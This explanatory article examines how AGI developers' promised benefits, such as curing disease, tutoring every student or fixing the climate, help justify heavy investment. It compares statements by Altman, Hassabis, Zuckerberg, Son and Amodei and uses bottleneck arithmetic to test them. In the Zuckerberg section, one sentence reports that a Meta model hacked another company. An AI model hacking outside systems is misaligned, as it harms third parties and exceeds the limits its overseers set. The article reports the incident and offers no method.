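# Promises about the benefits of AGI and their role in AI investment

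## What makes a claim about AGI a promise rather than a forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build it. While raising and spending very large sums, their leaders have said that AGI will cure diseases, help fix the climate, improve education and bring general abundance. Some also say they aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either, defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI capable of feats that no group of people could manage together.

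Most of the cost is computing power. A company needs many thousands of specialised chips to train a model on huge quantities of text and other data, and then more chips to serve its users. It has to pay for the chips, the data centers and the electricity long before customers cover the bill. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI already expected to need "substantial resources". In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, still described the company as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Investors cover the difference, and they want to know what they will get in return. Much of the answer consists of statements about what AGI will one day do.

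### What developers mean by AGI

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economic value. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". These definitions describe different systems. A system that could do every desk job but could not stack a shelf would meet Hassabis's definition and might well fail the charter's, since a great deal of paid work is physical. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which quotes Hassabis's wording alongside several others, faults it for leaving out physical work.

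Dan Hendrycks and colleagues attempted a more exact definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposed measuring abilities such as reading and writing, speed and memory one at a time, with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 and found them strong on tasks that drew on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are dated, but the method still works. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a system may count as AGI under one definition and not under another, so anyone who announces AGI should say which definition they are using.

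For some years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an early investor, contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in the clause's wording. According to a press report of December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI said that its payments to Microsoft would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

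Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that this sort of history shows the term has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit their financial arrangements. They have a point about the contract, since $100 billion of profit measures sales and is little evidence of intelligence. They are less persuasive against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition anyone with the test batteries can apply. The lack of a precise meaning is most harmful in claims like "AGI will cure cancer", because if cancer persists, the speaker can always reply that AGI has not arrived yet. A claim that names a disease, a measure and a year avoids this problem because people can check it without agreeing on what AGI is.

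### Three features of a promissory claim

A promissory claim is a statement about a future benefit in which someone with a part in producing that benefit asks others for money, permission or patience now. If the statement describes no benefit, it may be a warning. If the speaker has no part in producing the benefit, it is commentary, and if the speaker asks for nothing, it is closer to a forecast.

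A developer who makes a claim about AGI may know more than the listener, but also has a reason to sound certain. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes a similar tension in its study of past hopes for xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. Drawing on earlier work on certainty, Brown and Michael argued that people close to the laboratory tend to be less sure of a technology than those who only use its results, because they see how often things go wrong. Yet the same scientists make confident public claims when they need investment. Brown and Michael explained this by arguing that one person can move between the roles of researcher and entrepreneur without feeling any contradiction.

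The request is often easy to miss. It can be an open appeal for capital, but it can also be for planning consent, lighter regulation, or tolerance of losses and harms until the benefit comes. Sometimes the request is unstated and implied only by the occasion, as when an executive describes the future at the launch of a share sale.

Some people object to the word "promise" here. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, examined a Twitter dispute over a passage by David Keith, who works on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). The sociologist Jack Stilgoe called the passage a promise that the method would be cheap and technically easy. Keith did not see what promise he was supposed to be making, and the journalist Oliver Morton complained that the word implies a moral lapse if things turn out otherwise. Nerlich traced the dispute to two senses of the word.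 In everyday speech a promise creates an obligation, while scholars who study technology usually use the word to mean potential, as in "a promising student". The three features define a promise more loosely than everyday speech does, because the speaker need not have taken on an obligation, but more strictly than the scholarly sense, because they require a request. Keith's passage does not clearly contain a request, and Nerlich notes that Keith went straight on to describe the dangers.

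A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen. It can be scored against the outcome, and the forecaster need not ask anything of the listener. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950 (Audétat, 2022, *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*). Because he named an event and a year, his prediction could be checked, and it was wrong. Promises and forecasts overlap, since a promise with a date and a measure contains a forecast.

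Promissory claims also resemble plans, advertisements and lies, but differ from each. A plan with milestones sets dates for intermediate steps, so backers can check progress before the final benefit is due. In the early 1990s, for example, one British xenotransplantation company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996, so anyone could check that year whether they had begun. An advertisement also seeks money, but usually for something that already exists, which the buyer can try and perhaps return. Whether a claim is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Most people who make promissory claims presumably believe them, and Altman attributes OpenAI's heavy spending to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". The three features give no reason to doubt him, and a claim that has them is promissory whether or not the benefit appears.

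Hype raises expectations well beyond what the available evidence supports, so it is a matter of degree. Journalists with no stake in a technology can produce it, and so do scientists. Audétat describes a study by Ulrike Felt of how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity, a physics discovery of the late 1980s. The German and Austrian press kept largely to technical detail, as did the press in Switzerland, where researchers had made an important part of the discovery. American newspapers ran stories of technological dreams and a race with Japan. Felt linked the difference to money. American universities knew that their funding depended on public support, and physicists under financial pressure could use press attention when they bargained for grants. A developer's promise is not hype if it stays well within the evidence. The hardest claims to classify are those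 set so far ahead that no evidence yet bears on them, which Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls "deep hype".

### Sorting three statements

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". This is a rough forecast. An outsider could score it by taking "the next few years" to mean, say, four, and then estimating how much of the field's speed came from automated work. OpenAI would clearly help bring this result about, but that alone does not make the forecast a promise, since the statement includes no public benefit or request.

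In *Our principles*, Altman envisions "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". He writes that for prosperity to spread, governments may need to consider new economic models and "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure". The statement has a benefit, an involved speaker and a request, but no date or measure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a level of flourishing that people still struggle to imagine. Altman adds that the outcome "is not guaranteed", so no particular future would prove the statement wrong, which makes it an open-ended promise.

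The third statement is part forecast and part promise. On January 21, 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, stood beside President Trump at the announcement of Stargate, a project to build AI infrastructure in the United States. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, in remarks that Hanna and Bender quote. He said superintelligence would come next and solve problems that nobody had thought humanity could solve. The first claim is a forecast with a vague date. Almost two years later, it is reasonable to ask whether it has come true, though the answer depends on which definition of AGI Son had in mind. The claim about superintelligence is an open-ended promise. Son's words alone contain no request, but the occasion implied one, because an investor in the project and the president who backed it were publicly presenting the spending as the start of a "golden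 age".

Statements that mix a forecast with a promise need the most care, because people tend to treat evidence for one part as evidence for the other. Better scores on reasoning tests would support Son's forecast about AGI, but they would not show that reasoning can solve the problems he went on to mention.

### The sociology of expectations

Scholars have studied claims of this kind for about thirty years, in a field called the sociology of expectations. It grew out of work in the 1990s by Arie Rip and his doctoral student Harro van Lente, and in 2002 researchers from several disciplines formed an Expectations Network to compare cases such as stem cells and nanotechnology. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced the subject to a wider readership. They study the informal talk about the future that surrounds research, in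 places such as grant proposals, press interviews and investors' presentations. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, found that such expectations influence decisions at every level, from national policy to a single scientist's choice of measurements. The field's central idea is that expectations can be "performative", meaning that a claim about a technology can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make its fulfilment more likely. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies this idea to AI, where expected productivity already steers investment and construction.

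If a claim can change what happens, checking whether it is true leaves out its effects. Brown and Michael describe studying these effects as a shift from looking into the future to looking at how people use it in the present. Almost everyone they interviewed agreed that the early hopes for animal organs had been naive, but they disagreed about whether stem cells, then the newer field, would also disappoint. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig's kidney into a human being went against basic biology and stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher in Edinburgh expected the same obstacles, and blamed the pressure on scientists to exaggerate when they need money. Brown and Michael did not try to decide who was right. They pointed out that the surgeon's optimism helped stem-cell research win allies and the researcher's doubts made this harder, so both were shaping the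 future. Critics of AGI shape its future in the same way. But somebody deciding whether to fund stem cells did need to know which of the two was right, and studying the effects of their words could not settle that.

Individual claims usually belong to what Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call a "sociotechnical imaginary", a widely shared vision of a desirable future that institutions uphold and perform in public, and that science and technology are supposed to make attainable. They developed the concept to compare nations. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applies it to companies by examining two 2024 essays, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barkett finds that the two rivals differ in style and in their attitude to risk but describe AGI in much the same way, as something that history is bringing about and that their own firms are needed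 to guide.

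## What have AGI developers promised?

OpenAI's charter, the oldest of the main texts, commits the company to use any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all". Clark (2018) attached the recently published charter to his testimony for OpenAI to the US House of Representatives on April 18, 2018. The charter doesn't promise cures, cheap energy or better schools, and it gives no date, since "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain". Its firmest promises concern OpenAI's own conduct. If another project that took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This is a promise in the everyday sense, because OpenAI accepts an obligation. In later statements, OpenAI's leaders and their rivals say far more about benefits but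 mostly commit themselves to much less.

### Altman: from the climate to cancer

Altman (2024) listed many benefits in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay for a general audience that he posted on a personal website on September 23, 2024. Children would have virtual tutors in any subject and any language. "Fixing the climate", founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would "eventually become commonplace". He gave no dates for these benefits, but he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)" and that it could take longer. If "a few thousand" means two to four thousand, it would arrive between March 2030 and September 2035, so the forecast is loose, but people will eventually be able to check it.

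Altman argues in the essay that deep learning, the method current AI systems use to learn patterns from data, improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. This is a reason to expect better models, but it doesn't explain how a better model would cut carbon emissions. He justifies his call for more chips and power supply more directly, writing that unless the world builds enough of both, AI will become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and that mainly serves the rich.

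In January 2025, Altman (2025) admitted in *Reflections* that OpenAI's founders had not foreseen needing "such a crazy amount of capital". A month later, in *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that as intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value rises faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

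If, as the first observation holds, intelligence *I* equals *k* log *R*, where *R* is resources and *k* is a constant, then *R* equals e^(*I*/*k*), and each equal increase in intelligence multiplies the resources required by the same factor. Falling costs offset some of this growth, but the spending still makes sense only if value also grows fast enough. The case for investment therefore rests on the third observation. Altman supported the first observation with published scaling laws and the second with a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token (a fragment of text) between early 2023 and mid-2024. He gave no figures for the third. He relied instead on the promised benefits, among them "a world where we cure all diseases" and, by 2035, access for each person to as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025.

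*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman posted on June 10, 2025, gave nearer dates than before. Altman wrote that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. By 2035, people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonize space the next. He also explained more fully than in 2024 how this would happen. AI would speed up AI research, robots would build more robots and data centers, and the cost of intelligence would fall toward the cost of electricity. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the post's readership at nearly 600,000 and describes many of Altman's statements as "pitches". It also interprets the post as arguing that AI is all upside, which is unfair because Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that the safety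 problems still needed solving.

On September 23, 2025, a year after *The Intelligence Age*, Altman published *Abundant Intelligence*, his clearest attempt to link a promised benefit to a purchase of computing power. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could maybe "figure out how to cure cancer", or how to tutor every student on earth. A gigawatt is a measure of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Altman argued that too little computing power would force a choice between the two benefits, and that nobody wanted to make that choice, so "let's go build". The post contains no calculation that connects 10 gigawatts with a cure for cancer. The choice also looks less stark given the post's plan for a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Altman expected to need years to reach that rate, but a second 10 gigawatts would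 then take only ten weeks. He called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised to explain the financing later that year.

### Hassabis: disease and energy

The best-known promise about health came from Hassabis on *60 Minutes* in April 2025. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he expected AGI in five to ten years and thought faster drug design could put the end of disease within reach in the next decade. He said that designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could perhaps reduce that to months or even weeks.

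Demis Hassabis's own words about curing disease were more tentative than most retellings. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help, and when the interviewer pressed him on timing, he answered "maybe within the next decade or so". Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) includes both hedges but introduces them with the claim that AI "will be the end of all diseases". In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview from the same year, he looked "10-plus years" ahead and again said "maybe". He seems to have thought the end of disease was possible by about 2035, but he was not sure of it.

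Hassabis explains the wider benefits through what he calls "root-node problems", whose solutions open up many other problems that branch from them. His example, in a podcast conversation with Hannah Fry transcribed by Versolexis, was fusion. He said cheap fusion reactors would supply clean energy, reduce pollution and help with the climate. This account is more developed than Altman's because it names an intermediate step that engineers could achieve or fail to achieve. Hassabis has also named a smaller target, estimating in an interview with Harry Stebbings, as reported by Versolexis, that national electricity grids could become 30 to 40 percent more efficient.

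Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO, has also made a less measured claim, that AGI would let people colonize the galaxy, beginning in 2030 (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*).

Google pays for DeepMind, so Hassabis has less need than Altman to win over outside investors. The exception is Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. In public he has asked mainly for particular kinds of government action. On *60 Minutes* he called for companies and countries to coordinate on safety. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that lawmakers who acted before understanding the technology would almost certainly regulate it wrongly, which was worse than not regulating it. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on that interview, adds that he expected people to first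 notice AI's benefits to their own lives in health.

### Zuckerberg: superintelligence for each person

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, began promising "personal superintelligence for everyone" in a video (Fortune, 2025) and a letter. The letter came out hours before Meta's quarterly call with investors (TechYes). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* argued that he had not explained how the technology would help humanity.

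In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's manifesto of August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg answers part of that complaint. He promises everyone an agent that works around the clock on their health, finances and hobbies, and a tutor "with a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience". He recalls that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this to be possible "much sooner". To that end, Biohub, the couple's research organization, publishes AI models of cells and proteins that scientists use to design drugs. He also expects patients who take a direct part in research to help speed up trials and produce personalized treatments.

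Meta can finance much of this itself. PPC Land points out that the manifesto never mentions advertising, although Meta earned $59.36 billion from it in a single quarter. Zuckerberg asks regulators to approve treatments faster, governments to let companies build power plants and data centers more quickly, and lawmakers to avoid delaying American models "even by a month". Meta had begun advertising its optimism about AI in July, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the manifesto appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The manifesto does contain some commitments that outsiders can check, including free versions for billions of people and a role for Meta's independent directors in approving the safety criteria for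 new models.

### The statements side by side

The table sets these statements beside Son's remarks at the Stargate announcement and OpenAI's plan of June 2026.

| Statement | Benefit | Date given | Hedge | Mechanism | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter, April 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone | None | Timeline "uncertain" | None | "Substantial resources" |
| Altman, September 2024 | Tutors, a fixed climate, a space colony, all of physics | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days"; benefits undated | "It may take longer" | Deep learning improves with scale | More chips and energy |
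| Son, January 2025 | Answers to problems nobody expected to solve | AGI "very, very soon" | None | None | Support for Stargate (implied) |
| Hassabis on CBS News, April 2025 | An end to disease | About a decade | "Maybe" | Faster drug design | Coordination on safety |
| Altman, June 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy, space colonies | The 2030s | "Likely", "may", "maybe" | AI speeds up research; robots build robots | Public debate about limits on AI |
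| Altman, September 2025 | A cancer cure or a tutor for every student | None | "Maybe" | 10 gigawatts of compute | New infrastructure |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A personal AGI for everyone, faster growth | None for the benefits | "Will not happen automatically" | AI that does AI research | International coordination |
| Meta, August 2026 | Personal agents and tutors, an end to disease | "Much sooner" than 2100 | "We expect" | Biological models, patients in research | Faster approvals and construction, no delays to models |
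| Hassabis in 澎湃新闻, October 2026 | Better health first, then new physics | AGI in two to three years | Benefits "possible" | AI applied to science | No hasty regulation |

The promises are weakest in the mechanism column. When speakers give a mechanism, they usually explain how AI will improve or how research will speed up, but they say little about how a discovery would reach a patient, a power grid or a classroom.

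### Barkett's reading of two essays

If developers explain little about how AGI would produce these benefits, their statements must get their authority from something else. Barkett looks for it in the writing, comparing *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the latter, an essay of about ten thousand words from October 2024, Amodei argues that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text's wording and omissions accomplish, and finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

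Barkett describes a "self-exemption move," in which an author distances himself from people who make grand prophecies and then makes some himself. Amodei writes that he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts the end of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. Another move, "teleological naturalization," presents AGI as the next stage of a process that began long ago, so that choices by particular companies and investors look like the course of history. Altman does this when he traces a path from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.

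In "qualified acknowledgment", the author admits a problem and immediately plays it down. Altman concedes that AI will change the labor market, then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Both essays use "implicit indispensability" by describing a future that only companies such as the authors' own could bring about, while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors. Their "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm.

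Barkett's examples of naturalization and indispensability are convincing. The case for self-exemption is weaker, because it depends almost entirely on Amodei. Barkett's only evidence from Altman is a sentence conceding that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". That sentence admits risk, so it belongs under qualified acknowledgment, and Altman never disowns the role of prophet. Barkett also risks treating every caveat as a rhetorical device, despite proposing a test that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei's essay lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. Barkett accepts that the list is a serious attempt to set bounds, but then treats it mainly as a way of making optimistic numbers look calculated.

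Barkett also acknowledges that close reading can show how an essay works but not whether readers believed it, that two essays are a small sample, and that the study has no comparison case, such as a similar company whose leader wrote about AGI without these moves. Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so their resemblance probably comes from the position they share. But the essays appeared within weeks of each other and belong to the same genre, and Barkett concedes that imitation or common market pressures may partly explain the similarity.

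Later texts offer a rough test of Barkett's argument. In his manifesto, Zuckerberg relies heavily on naturalization, describing an "arc of human civilization" that bends toward individual power. But he explicitly presents Meta as indispensable, naming the company throughout and warning that power will shift toward large institutions if other labs lead. This does not refute Barkett, who limits the argument to firms with OpenAI's and Anthropic's stance on safety and policy. Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* is harder to reconcile with the argument because he wrote openly about revenue and financing in it, only a year after the essay Barkett studied.

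### How the claims changed

Between 2024 and late 2026, the forecast dates for AGI moved closer but the dates for its benefits did not, as Hassabis's forecasts show most clearly. In April 2025 he expected AGI between 2030 and 2035. By June 2026, as 澎湃新闻 recounts, he was saying three to five years, and by October two to three, which puts AGI in 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports this change. But in February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that a golden era lay 10 to 15 years ahead, which means 2036 at the earliest. In an interview published the same year (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he expected the biggest scientific advances to come from combining different fields over the next ten to twenty years. His 2025 forecasts allowed AGI and the end of disease to arrive at about the same time, whereas his 2026 forecasts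 leave at least seven years between AGI and the golden era. This is not strictly a postponement, since a golden era is not the same as an end to disease.

Zuckerberg's promise on disease moved closer and became vaguer at once. "This century" has a last day, and "much sooner" does not.

Other claims became more specific. Zuckerberg went from a general statement about human progress to a list of services. Isomorphic had cancer drugs in preclinical testing in February 2026 and planned its first human trial by the end of the year, a milestone that anyone can check. OpenAI now expects internally that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. These more specific claims mostly concern the companies' own products, trials and research, over which they have the most control.

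Climate benefits have largely disappeared from developers' promises. Altman put the climate first among his "astounding triumphs" in 2024, but it appears in none of his four 2025 posts described above, nor in OpenAI's two 2026 statements. Zuckerberg makes no climate promise beyond the environmental record of Meta's own data centers. Hassabis still promises climate benefits, through fusion and the power grid. A TIME profile of him describes a future of free, zero-carbon energy in which people restore damaged ecosystems.

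OpenAI has also moved away from naming diseases. Its June 2026 plan mentions help with a medical bill, a new skill or an aging parent, and giving everyone a personal AGI. Even the term AGI has become less common, occurring twelve times in the charter and twice in Altman's *Our principles*, which is longer.

The developers differ in how cautiously they make their promises. Son hedged none of his, and Zuckerberg says everyone "will have" each item on his list. Altman hedges about individual benefits but is confident about the overall direction. Hassabis attaches a "maybe" to most of his claims about disease but not to his dates for AGI. The developers disagree most about speed. OpenAI wants an international body that could slow frontier development when safety requires it, while Meta argues that a delay of even a month could endanger American leadership.

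## Would more intelligence solve these problems?

Most of the developers' promises depend on the same argument, which has four premises:

1. The problem persists because people lack the knowledge to solve it, or the skilled workers to apply what they know.
2. AGI will supply knowledge and skilled work cheaply.
3. People can test the results and turn them into something usable, such as a drug or a power plant.
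4. Governments, companies, hospitals and schools will adopt them.

If all four premises hold for a problem, AGI should solve it or at least make it much smaller. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding, and the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 41 percent. If one premise fails, the others can't make up for it. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet the disease survived until a worldwide campaign ended it in the 1970s. For much of that time, people had a vaccine but lacked the means or the will to deliver it everywhere.

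Altman's figures on scaling and falling prices support the claim that AGI will make knowledge cheap. He also claims that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially, but this assumes that testing and adoption will follow. Amodei has done more than any other developer to defend the whole argument.

### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, and can carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His predictions cover the five to ten years after such a system exists. In 2024, he thought it could exist as early as 2026. He repeated the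 same definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is about the risks of AI.

The essay's main idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to labor or land is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains nothing by training another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five factors that can hold back even a very intelligent system.

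| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Part of the general argument at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | Testing |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Supply of knowledge, testing |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, far more computing power extends a prediction only slightly | Supply of knowledge |
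| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Adoption |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Putting results to use |

Some of these limits weaken with time. Powerful AI could not make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a cell test that replaces the mouse experiment. It could not produce missing physics data, but it might help people build a larger particle accelerator sooner. Amodei therefore expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and to limit it less over time. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence adds little where something else is scarce.

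Amodei makes his fullest case for biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known of CRISPR as part of bacterial immune systems since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began small and neglected, so heavy funding doesn't explain them. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He therefore forecasts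 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

These are good reasons to believe that biology is short of insight, but they don't support any particular number, and Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories and find it easier to win grants. Amodei himself writes that a lack of support from other scientists often delayed promising work for years, as happened to the inventor of mRNA vaccines. In that case somebody already had the good idea and institutions neglected it, so more good ideas would not have solved the problem.

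He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and thinks AI could make reductions of 95 percent or more possible. If the death rate kept falling by 2 percent a year, it would be about 36 percent of its starting level after 50 years and 13 percent after 100, and a 95 percent reduction would take about 148 years. Compressing a century of progress into a decade would therefore prevent most cancer deaths, as he says, but it would reach a 95 percent reduction only if AI also improved on the historical trend.

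Amodei is more confident that AI can invent technologies than that it can reduce poverty, because of human constraints such as corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments. He describes growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario" that would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need the full ten years to come near China's level of roughly $13,000. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor peace or democracy.

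### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the whole however fast the other steps become. Suppose that AI can accelerate a share *f* of the time a project takes, and makes that share *s* times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

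Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. It applies equally well to research. Suppose a 12-year project has scientists spend three years reading, planning and analyzing, and nine years growing cells, building equipment and waiting for results. If AI can accelerate only the first kind of work, *f* is 0.25. Doing that work ten times as fast cuts the project to 9.3 years. Doing it instantly would save less than four more months, so the project would still take nine years and be only 1.33 times as fast as the original.

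| Share AI can accelerate (*f*) | Gain if *s* = 10 | Gain if *s* = 100 | Gain if *s* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

A tenfold gain needs *f*, the share of the project that AI speeds up, to be at least 0.9, even if AI speeds up that share without limit. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, *f* has to be about 0.91. At 10 times, the bottom of his range, it has to be 1, so no part of the project could wait on the physical world, which is true of very little experimental biology today.

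The formula, however, describes one project with a fixed series of steps, and much of Amodei's case concerns ways around it. The simplest is to run more projects at once. If each project still takes nine years but laboratories run 7.5 times as many, they will produce ten times as many results per decade (1.33 × 7.5 = 10). Amodei can therefore entertain the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years while doubting that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one. But parallel work doesn't shorten individual projects, so three nine-year projects that each depend on the one before still take 27 years, however many laboratories there are. Somebody also has to pay for the extra laboratories, build them and staff them.

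AI might also raise the success rate. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a team needs ten attempts on average. If choosing better experiments raises the rate to one in two, the team needs only two, a fivefold gain even if each attempt takes just as long. Or AI might remove a step. If a simulation replaced six of the nine years of physical work in the imagined project, and the thinking took no time, the project would take three years instead of twelve. But researchers would first have to show by experiment that the simulation was accurate enough to replace the physical work.

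So Amodei could still be right, but anyone who promises a tenfold gain in a field where *f* is low should explain which of these ways around the limit will work there and what it will cost.

### Problems that persist for other reasons

The arithmetic counts a solution once somebody has found and tested it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, challenges the assumption that finding solutions is the hard part. Problems such as climate change seem intractable partly because solving them takes huge-scale coordination among people who habitually pursue their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and arrive in time at a bearable cost, and such a solution may not exist. The chapter rightly objects that enthusiasts explain very little about how superhuman abilities would resolve such problems. It opposes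 the proposal to accept more climate damage now from AI's energy use in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later.

This objection is strongest where a remedy already exists and people don't get it. Amodei concedes that many existing health measures have yet to reach everyone who needs them, and a greater ability to invent things is of limited use there. But new technology can sometimes make the coordination easier, and in those cases AI would help by reducing how much people have to agree on. Malaria has been hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment each time they catch it, and a vaccine that worked after a single dose would require much less work from a health service. Cell phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without needing a charitable campaign. Amodei hopes that cheaper clean technology will likewise make many objections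 to climate action moot.

The chapter is less convincing about what AI can do. It expresses doubt that fluency in language is any reason to expect scientific creativity, and it treats useful superintelligence as remote. Events in 2026 have made much of that doubt outdated, at least in mathematics. Its point that intelligence has many dimensions has held up better. A system may surpass every mathematician and still be no better than an experienced diplomat at getting rival governments to sign a treaty.

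Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the hope that AGI could take over the work of the institutions themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that AGI doesn't hold out the promise of a truly "post-human bureaucracy". Amodei is also skeptical that an AI could plan a whole economy, and he doesn't think governments should hand over economic policy to one that could.

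### How fast would institutions adopt the results?

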